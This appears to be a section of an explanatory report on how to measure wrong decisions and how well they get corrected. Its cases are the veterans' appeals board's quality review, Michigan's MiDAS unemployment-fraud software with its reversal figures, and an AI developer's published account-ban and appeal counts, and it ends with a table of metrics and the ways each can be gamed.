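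Chance determined which draft decisions got the extra check, so the checked and unchecked cases should otherwise have been alike. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used this as a natural experiment covering nearly 600,000 cases. If the check worked, veterans whose draft decisions went through it should have appealed to the next court less often or won there less often. The study found no appreciable effect on either, and its estimates were precise because it covered so many cases.

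They think this happened because the Board used the same check to correct errors and to measure its own accuracy. Every error the attorneys recorded lowered the accuracy rate the Board reported to Congress, so the Board had an incentive to count few. According to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, published by SIEPR, the Stanford institute where the lead researcher works, the Board reported accuracy of 91–95% for over a decade. Yet when veterans appealed decisions the attorneys had passed as free of error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them.

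That doesn't mean three-quarters of the decisions the attorneys passed were wrong, because veterans are more likely to appeal a weak decision, and a court may send a case back because the judge explained it badly, after which the veteran can still lose. But the attorneys were clearly ignoring many faults that the court considered serious. David Ames, who once ran the Board's quality office and co-wrote the study, said the office's attorneys were producing "an essentially arbitrary number" when they could have been reducing errors.

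The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined how the Board calculated that number. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) describes a sampling method that was sound in most respects. The Board checked about 300 drafts a month, enough for a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points over a year. In 2022 its attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer of its two appeals procedures, an accuracy rate of 91.9%, just short of the 92% goal.

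However, the attorneys recorded only errors that the Board called "undebatable", and a majority of the team and its chief had to agree on each one. One official calculated each year's rate, and nobody checked the work. The Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years GAO examined. It also didn't track whether judges corrected the errors the attorneys pointed out, so some veterans may have received decisions that the Board knew were faulty.

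The definition of an error can also make an organisation look less accurate than it is. In 2002, GAO found that the Board understated its accuracy by counting as errors faults in format that would not have led the court to reverse the decision or send it back. The margin of error would not reflect either mistake.

From 2019 to 2022 the court sent back, at least in part, more than 80% of the cases that veterans appealed. In the Board's partial defence, about three-quarters of the reasons for sending cases back concerned inadequate explanations. Board officials said the standard for an adequate explanation was so subjective that the court could send back almost any case, often by agreement between the parties and without a judge examining it. Court officials told GAO that such agreements generally involved an admission that the department had made an error or needed more information.

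The Board has since begun requiring judges to respond in writing when the attorneys find an error. GAO's follow-up still listed all four of its recommendations as open, including one to study whether judges decide similar cases consistently. GAO reports that the Board rejects that recommendation because it might pressure independent judges. This objection seems weak, because the Board could study consistency without enforcing it. A bill in the US Congress would require the Board to correct the errors it finds, as far as practicable.

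The invented agency could copy the random selection, which let outsiders discover that the check didn't work. Only about 100 of its cases reach a tribunal each year, too few to show a modest improvement, so it would need to compare the audited error rates of reviews with and without the extra check. The people who define and count the errors should not work for the manager whose results depend on the count.

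### Re-examining Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan eventually reviewed almost every decision that its software had helped to make. From October 2013 to August 2015, its Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to identify suspected unemployment benefit fraud and impose penalties. The software decided some cases alone and passed others to an investigator.

The 93% figure often cited in accounts of this affair comes from a first batch of cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) shows. Michigan Building Trades (2017) reports that the state had reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93% of those reviewed. Some later accounts, including The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, apply the percentage to every case.

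The full results came in August 2017, in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases re-examined | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency reversed 43,928 of these 62,784 findings (70%), according to SBAM, a Michigan business association. That rate is still terrible, but it is well below the 93% in the first batch, which consisted of cases that software had decided alone. If all of those cases are among the 40,195 in the table, the agency reversed only about 74% of the software's remaining findings. The cases an agency finishes first are not a random sample, so their reversal rate may not hold for the rest.

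Far fewer findings were reversed when an investigator was involved, but the agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random, so they may have received the clearer ones. Even with an investigator involved, the agency had to withdraw more than 40% of findings.

None of the people in these 62,784 cases had appealed, while another 4,955 cases had ended on appeal. Even if all those appeals succeeded, they corrected only about 10% of the wrong findings, close to the 9% in the invented agency's example. Poor notices may help explain why so few people appealed. According to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people it accused, so they could not appeal in time.

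Open Minds also reports that MiDAS had a 92% error rate, because only 8% of appeals confirmed the fraud. This confuses the reversal rate with the error rate. The two were not wildly different here, but only re-examining cases that were not appealed could show this.

It also matters what the agency counted as wrong. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. They should not have faced a fraud penalty, though many did owe the overpayment. An interim account of the cases involving staff, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals:

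- In 72%, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter to decide that someone was working while claiming benefits, much as Robodebt did with annual income. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this.
- In 15%, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information.
- In 7.5%, it already had relevant information that had arrived after the decision.
- In 5%, there had been no overpayment, and without one there could be no fraud.
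- In 0.5%, the state's hearing system had sent the case back.

The agency reversed the averaged cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were reluctant to do. Some of those claimants may have committed fraud that the agency could no longer prove. Even so, the agency lacked proper grounds for the penalty in most of the cases, which is a serious failing.

The second reason on the list supports contacting people during an audit, because an examiner who read only the original files would have missed those errors, which made up about one in seven of the total.

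Michigan could have discovered that it had a problem without re-examining more than 60,000 cases. If an auditor had checked 100 randomly chosen findings in the first few months and 70 had been wrong, the margin of error would have been 9 percentage points. The agency could have suspended the system on that evidence long before August 2015 and then re-examined everyone's case. By August 2017, it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

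### Account bans by an AI developer

AI developers also make decisions about individuals when they close users' accounts. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes the number of accounts it bans, appeals it receives and bans it overturns. The most recent figures are in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
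|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) recorded 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025, an appeal rate of about 5%. The percentages are approximate because the company rounds its figures and an appeal in one period may concern a ban in the previous one. The number of bans for late 2025 comes from No AI Lockout, a campaign that copied it from Anthropic's page.

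The reversal rate roughly tripled between late 2025 and early 2026, while the number of bans rose almost eightfold. The company's detection may have become less accurate as it banned more people. The company may also have improved its reviews or become more lenient, or the additional people it banned may have had better grounds for appeal. The published counts fit all of these explanations.

They also don't include the error rate, so the correction rate could be almost anything. If 1% of the 11.4 million bans were wrong, the 42,000 successful appeals would have corrected 37% of those 114,000 bans. If 5% were wrong, the correction rate would be about 7%. If the company overturned every wrong ban and no others, the correction rate would be 100% and the error rate only 0.37%.

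The low request rate isn't necessarily a bad sign, since some banned accounts may belong to people who open them in bulk and have no interest in appealing. Anthropic says it may ban accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service, or registration from an unsupported location. To appeal, a user has to log in with the banned account and fill out a form, which is probably easy for most people but impossible for someone who has lost access to the account.

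An audit could estimate the share of bans that are wrong, but a sample of 600 would be too small. If about 1% were wrong, the examiners would find around six, with a margin of error almost as large as the estimate. They would need about 9,500 cases to reduce the margin to 0.2 percentage points. They should also sample each ground for a ban separately and distinguish bulk accounts from those of individual users. Otherwise, a few operators with thousands of accounts each could dominate the results. The examiners might have to read users' conversations, so the company would need to limit who sees them and for how long.

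Until a company publishes such an audit, neither it nor its critics can use the appeal figures to show how often it wrongly bans people. The same is true of American health insurers that publish how many denials they overturn.

### What to measure

An organisation should publish several measures together, because manipulating one often shows up in another. A team that upholds every refusal will have a low reversal rate but will also miss the errors planted to test its reviews. Publishing the definitions and the number of cases behind each percentage also makes manipulation harder.

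| Measure | What it shows | How an organisation can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Request rate | How often people challenge refusals | Hide the form, set short deadlines, or fail to log complaints made by telephone |
| Reversal rate | How often reviewers change the decisions that people challenge | Press reviewers to uphold refusals, or record reversals as "new applications" |
| Reversal rate at a tribunal | How often the organisation loses the disputes that reach a hearing | Settle the weakest cases just before the hearing |
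| Audited error rate | What share of all refusals were wrong | Define errors narrowly, or check only the original file |
| Error rate in small groups | Whether the system fails particular kinds of people | Merge a badly affected group into a larger one |
| Correction rate | What share of wrong refusals the organisation put right | Underestimate the number of wrong refusals |
| Planted errors caught | Whether reviewers notice mistakes | Plant obvious mistakes, or warn reviewers which cases are tests |
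| Planted correct refusals reversed | Whether reviewers grant benefits to people who don't qualify | Plant only cases that are plainly ineligible |
| Staff time per review | Whether reviewers had time to consider the evidence | Leave files open on the screen after deciding |
| Waiting time | How long people go without an answer | Start the clock late, or close cases and reopen them |
| Errors corrected after an audit | Whether the organisation acts on what it finds | Count a letter inviting someone to reapply as a correction |
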